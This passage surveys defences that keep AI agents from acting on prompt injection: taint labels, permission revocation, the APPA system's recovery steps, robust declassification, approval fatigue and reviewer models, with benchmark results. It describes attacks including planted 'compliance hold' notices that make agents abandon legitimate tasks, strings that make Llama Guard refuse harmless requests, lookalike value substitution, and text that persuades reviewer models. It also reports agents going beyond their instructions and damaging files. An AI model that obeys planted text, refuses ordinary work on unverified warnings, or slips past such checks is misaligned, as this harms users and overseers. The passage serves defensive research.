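An attacker who controls every label the model produces can empty M, which leaves only the protection from the records, or enlarge M, which blocks work. Neither change gives the agent a permission it would lack under the records alone.

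Records cannot replace the model's judgment entirely. A log can show that Alice approved a payment or that a recipient's name came from a certain file, but not that a payment is what she meant by her request. MetaPermit addresses that question by testing whether the arguments fit the request. Under the stricter division, this test could only be used to deny an action. A payment would need a recorded permission, and the model could still block it if the recipient did not fit. If planted text deceived the model, this extra check would fail, but the payment would still need the recorded permission.

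## What automatic revocation costs and who may restore a permission

Even if every attribute is correct, the four positions differ on what happens after an agent reads something untrusted. Under a monotonic policy or a strict permission ceiling, the agent loses no permissions by reading, so nobody has to restore any. Under Rule B or a taint label, ordinary reading can prevent the agent from finishing a task. Nora's agent has to read the vendor's document to summarise it. If the next item on her list is to update a supplier's bank details, the agent can no longer do it.

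Labels on whole sessions make this common. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes them as sound but unusable for an agent's memory, because one excerpt from an untrusted web page taints everything the session produced. Labelling each item separately blocks less work, but an attacker can then write text that obscures where a claim came from, so the item may be labelled as more trusted than it should be.

### Blocking an agent on purpose

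Anyone who can get such an agent to read their text can deliberately stop its work. A one-line email is enough, because a taint label depends on a text's source, not its wording. The attack has an effect only if the agent would otherwise have read nothing untrusted, since a task that already includes a stranger's document has lost the permission anyway. Designs that keep untrusted text out of the main model's context, such as FIDES, are harder to block this way.

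Labels that list permitted readers also let someone revoke an agent's permission by sharing a file. Suppose Vera shares a file that only she and Nora may read. Once the agent reads it, the context is untrusted and Omar is no longer among its permitted readers, so the agent cannot email him.

Deliberate blocking through taint labels is a consequence of the design, but no published test appears to have measured it. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured a related attack that works by persuasion. Xiao planted a notice headed "URGENT COMPLIANCE HOLD" in material that agents read during legitimate tasks. The notice included a statement that it was unverified, and official records showed no such hold. The table gives the share of 51 task pairs in which the agent completed the clean version but failed the version with the notice.

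| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that puts caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini completed 96% of the clean tasks with either prompt, so testing only clean tasks would not have revealed the weakness. On a subset of 15 tasks, Xiao told the agents to check a warning against official records before stopping, and gave them correct tags for each record's source. Completion rose from 13–33% under the cautious prompt to 73–100%. The same check would not help with a taint label, which stays in place even if the text turns out to be true.

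Separate safety models have the same kind of weakness. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, 2024) found strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3 reject over 97% of harmless requests. The attacker needed access to the model's parameters and the user's prompt template. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that planted text slowed guarded agents by a factor of up to 148.

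### Why further reading never clears a label

An agent that meets an obstacle usually looks for more information. In APPA, the system of Kravchenko and colleagues, that cannot help with a refusal caused by the session's label. A call that sends data to a set of recipients S, and needs trust of at least m, must satisfy

S ⊆ R and t ≥ m

where (R, t) is the session's label. If the agent reads something labelled (R′, t′), the two tests become

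S ⊆ R ∩ R′ and min(t, t′) ≥ m

A recipient who is missing from R is also missing from R ∩ R′, and taking a minimum cannot raise a trust level that is already below m. Any test that failed before the read therefore still fails after it.

APPA applies these tests to the label the session would have after the call. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. In one test workflow, a tool opens a confidential financial file and emails it to outside lawyers. APPA refuses the call because it includes the file's declared label in the check. A monitor that checked only the current label would permit the call, because the session has not yet read anything confidential. After a permitted call, APPA also checks what the tool actually returned before the result enters the model's context.

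Besides the label, APPA keeps a log of effects that tools have successfully completed. A policy can require an effect to be in the log, for example that someone has recorded legal clearance before the agent emails contract terms. It can also require an effect to be absent from the log, for example that the agent has not yet sent a release announcement. By the sign rule, a logged effect is a granting attribute in the clearance rule and a restricting attribute in the announcement rule.

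### Four ways to recover from a refusal

When APPA refuses a call, it searches for a sequence of approved steps that would make the call acceptable and reports what it finds. There are four kinds of step.

| Step | What it changes | What it can resolve |
|---|---|---|
| complete a prerequisite | adds an effect to the log | a required earlier step is missing |
| obtain a ruling on one exact call | neither the label nor the log | a failed label or log condition, if the authority may waive it |
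| use a trusted transformation or relabelling | the label of one value | an incoming value is too restricted or has no label |
| read in a child branch | only the child's label | a read would restrict the main session |

Kravchenko and colleagues list transformations among the ways to clear a label block, but a transformation only helps if it runs before the raw text reaches the model. APPA combines the cleaned value's label with the session's by the same intersection and minimum, so cleaning a document after the agent has read the original does not restore any permission. Relabelling helps when APPA refused a call because a value had no label and a trusted classifier can supply one. If a label has already fallen, only a ruling can clear the block.

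A ruling is also needed when a permission requires that something has not happened, and it has. Suppose a rule lets an agent send an announcement only if the log doesn't already contain one. The log only grows, so once an announcement is logged, no later action can remove it. An authority with explicit power to waive the condition can approve one more announcement. The waiver doesn't change the log, so a third announcement would need another waiver.

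The log contains only effects that tools report as successful. If the mail server delivers the announcement but the connection drops before the server confirms delivery, the log has no entry and APPA permits a duplicate. Agenra uses up a permission before the tool runs, so it can refuse a retry even when the announcement was never sent.

### One email from refusal to sending

Kravchenko and colleagues trace a support agent that has to fetch a customer ticket, file a public GitHub issue and send an email. The ticket is for internal staff only. Suppose the email is addressed to the customer, who is outside the company.

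1. The agent asks for the ticket. APPA calculates that reading it would cut the permitted readers down to internal staff, so it pauses and lists the alternatives.
2. The agent accepts the restriction and reads the ticket. It can no longer file the public issue.
3. The agent tries to email the customer. APPA refuses, because the customer is not among the permitted readers.
4. An authority, such as a support manager, receives the exact call, with its recipient and text. The company has set in advance which exceptions this authority may grant.
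5. The manager approves, and APPA records the ruling and sends the email in a single step.

The permitted readers are still internal staff only. The agent needs a new ruling to send the customer a second email, or to send the first one if it changes the text.

The agent could have kept its permissions at step 1 by having a trusted tool remove the private parts of the ticket first, or by reading the ticket in a child branch. APPA lets the agent itself accept a restriction, because accepting one can only remove permissions. A planted instruction could therefore lead the agent to accept an unnecessary restriction, which is another way to block its work.

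### Child branches and false values

A child branch is a disposable copy of the session. The child starts with the parent's context and current label, because a fresh label could let it release secrets the parent had already read. It then reads the untrusted material, which lowers only its own label. If the parent discards the child, the parent's label stays the same. Emails the child has already sent cannot be recalled, and their effects remain in the shared log.

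The parent defines a form before the child reads anything, so that it can get an answer back without the untrusted text. For a public bug report, the form might contain a ticket number, a severity and a component, and the child would choose the last two from fixed lists. APPA rejects free text, so the child cannot pass a planted instruction back to the parent in words.

A malicious report could still lead the child to mark a critical fault as minor or return the number of a different ticket, and APPA would accept the form as valid. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this gap and let the company decide whether to treat the returned values as trusted. If it does, the attacker can choose among the permitted answers. Otherwise, the values lower the parent's trust when they arrive, which the branch was supposed to prevent.

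Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, built 78 tasks around this kind of substitution, such as replacing a colleague's email address with a close lookalike. An unprotected agent running GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the attacker's value in 38.5% of the tasks. These agents did not use child branches, but every planted value had the correct type and would have passed a check on form alone.

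### What APPA's tests measured

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 episodes with three models. Of these, 3,600 used AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks about poisoned memory, hijacked agents and data theft, and 3,000 used Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows. Half the episodes used a "chaos" prompt that encouraged the model to take shortcuts and follow embedded instructions. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes where APPA's rules were in force. The agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. The table pools the models and prompts.

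| Configuration | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks that succeeded | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| permissive control | 89.7% | 36.7% | 91.0% | 32.8% |
| FIDES, labels and rules only | 66.4% | 14.4% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| FIDES with hidden variables | 47.4% | 8.6% | 41.0% | 31.2% |
| APPA | 70.8% | 0% | 89.2% | 0% |

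The comparison with FIDES is weak evidence. Kravchenko and colleagues, who state no affiliation beyond an archestra.ai email address, designed Bench-Corp around APPA's mechanisms and wrote the FIDES policies themselves. The workflows depended on exact recipients, the order of steps and sending something only once, but the FIDES policies had no rules for these. The 1,320 episodes also repeat only 44 different tasks, so they support a narrower claim than 1,320 different tasks would.

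A test that removed parts of APPA shows more about how revocation affects task completion. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, the full system completed 88.0% of tasks. It completed 56.5% without child branches and 35.0% without the recovery steps that follow a refusal. No attack succeeded against either reduced version. On these workflows, then, the refusals alone were enough to stop the attacks, and more than half of the tasks the full system completed depended on the recovery steps.

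### Who may relax a restriction

Every recovery step that relaxes a restriction gives an attacker a new target. If a stranger's note can convince whoever restores permissions that the secret figures are already public, the label fails to protect them. In computer security, the principle of robust declassification addresses this problem. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) traces it to work by Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers in 2001. Declassification means deliberately releasing secret information. Under the formulation in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), it is robust if attackers can't influence whether information is disclosed or what is disclosed.

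*Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) illustrates it with two tiny programs, in which s is secret, p is public and u is untrusted input:

p := s

if u = 1 then p := s

The program on the first line is robust even though it always publishes the secret, because no untrusted party affects whether it does so. The conditional program publishes the secret less often but is not robust, because whoever controls u decides whether the secret is published. The principle restricts who controls a release, but a release that satisfies it can still be unwise.

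Endorsement, the corresponding step for trust, can make declassification unsafe. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) points out that endorsed data may influence later declassifications, so the guarantee holds only if nobody has endorsed anything. Suppose Nora endorses the vendor's document, and the document asks for last quarter's sales figures. The agent's context still counts as trusted, so the "trusted action" rule described earlier lets it send Vera the secret figures. Nora meant to vouch for the document, but she has in effect let its author decide what the agent discloses.

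APPA limits the damage by fixing in advance which exceptions each authority may approve. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls everything the model reads cannot obtain an exception outside those limits. Within the limits, the attacker can still choose what the agent asks for, so safety depends on how well the authority judges the request.

### People and approval fatigue

People who approve many requests stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in one prompt during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

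A vendor published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated check. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Independent evidence points the same way, however. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, so a long record of approvals may reflect habit more than trust.

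User fatigue also means that blocking calls could lead to a leak. If each refused call prompts the user for approval, an attacker who can taint an agent's context can trigger more prompts, and a tired user is more likely to approve the call that leaks data. Nobody seems to have tested an attack that combines tainted context with user fatigue.

Even an attentive person may lack the facts needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that those facts may not be in the action itself. An email to Vera looks harmless unless the prompt also shows that the agent has read the secret file.

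One remedy is to ask users fewer, broader questions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. If the user endorses the email once, the agent can carry out all ten items. Otherwise the user must approve each consequential step separately. Their agent, Prudentia, uses the label rules to choose between requesting an endorsement and requesting individual approval. The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, with approvals totaled over all completed tasks.

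| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| asks only when a label rule fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, asks when a label rule fails | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Label rules save people work compared with an agent that always asks, because they identify calls that need no approval. But asking a user to endorse a whole email is riskier than asking about a single call, because a user who endorses a ten-item email without reading it also approves any planted item.

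ConLeash instead offers limited standing permissions, such as letting the agent search one project folder from now on. In Li and colleagues' study of 16 people, participants chose these 3.5 times as often as they granted standing permission for a whole tool in the comparison system. ConLeash also lets users write prohibitions that no later approval can override, which protects them from approvals they give when tired.

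### Fixed rules and second models

A fixed rule does not get tired and cannot be persuaded. Seip and colleagues use one to endorse values that an agent finds in untrusted parts of a screen. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends termcolor. The check has two steps:

1. A component that has not seen the recommendation works out what to expect from trusted sources, such as the user's request or the main model's own knowledge.
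2. Ordinary code compares the recommended name with that expectation, and the agent may use the name only if they match.

The forum post cannot affect the expectation or the comparison. An attacker can block the task by making the check fail, but cannot get a value of their own choosing accepted. For an email recipient, the expectation could come from the user's contact book.

No attack succeeded in any of the tests. On the 78 substitution tasks, the protected agent running GPT-5.6 Luna completed 69.2%, compared with 60.3% for an unprotected agent, which often adopted the attacker's value. When there was no attack, completion fell from 91.9% to 49.5% on 99 web tasks and from 58.3% to 38.9% on a small set of desktop tasks. Much of the loss came from values that no trusted source could confirm. For example, if a user wants to buy a laptop in a certain condition, often only the seller's description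 gives the condition. The design protects only against manipulation, so the agent could still post something confidential.

A second model can judge requests that no written rule covers, but untrusted text may persuade it too. Seip and colleagues note that a planted package name could contain an argument for its own approval. Some attackers got past Kairos's reviewing model this way.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes tool outputs, where planted text usually arrives, and the agent's explanations, which might contain persuasive excuses. This comes close to robust declassification, although a call's arguments can still include words the agent copied from an attacker. The model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent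 had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and refers the decision to a person.

In the experiment with paid testers, a later version of this reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. That made it much safer than a distracted person, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives the reviewer even less information for decisions about releasing data. Its reviewing model receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output only if the two are unrelated. It could not approve a useful exception, such as the email to the support customer, if the text drew on the ticket.

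### Measuring whether the cost is acceptable

Whether revocation is worth its cost depends on quantities that researchers have so far measured separately. Let a₀ be the average number of harmful actions per task without revocation and a₁ the number with it, including those that somebody wrongly approves. Let h be the average harm of such an action, b the additional share of tasks that fail, v the value of a task, n the number of approval requests per task and c the cost of answering one. Revocation pays if

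(a₀ − a₁) × h > b × v + n × c

A company whose agent moves money will have a large h and can accept many failed tasks, but even a small b may be too much for an agent that sorts newsletters.

a₁ is likely to rise with n as people tire, so the terms are not independent. Kravchenko and colleagues measured successful attacks and completed tasks but left approval fatigue to future work. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals, assuming that a person would answer each one correctly. Anthropic measured how often people answer wrongly, but for ordinary command prompts, not requests to lift a label.

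A decisive experiment would measure all of these on the same tasks, with and without revocation. Real users would answer the approval requests over full working days, and a few of those requests would be harmful. The experiment would also need an attacker who tries only to stop the work. Such an attacker raises b and n without ever causing a forbidden action, so a benchmark that counts only forbidden actions would score the defence as perfect.
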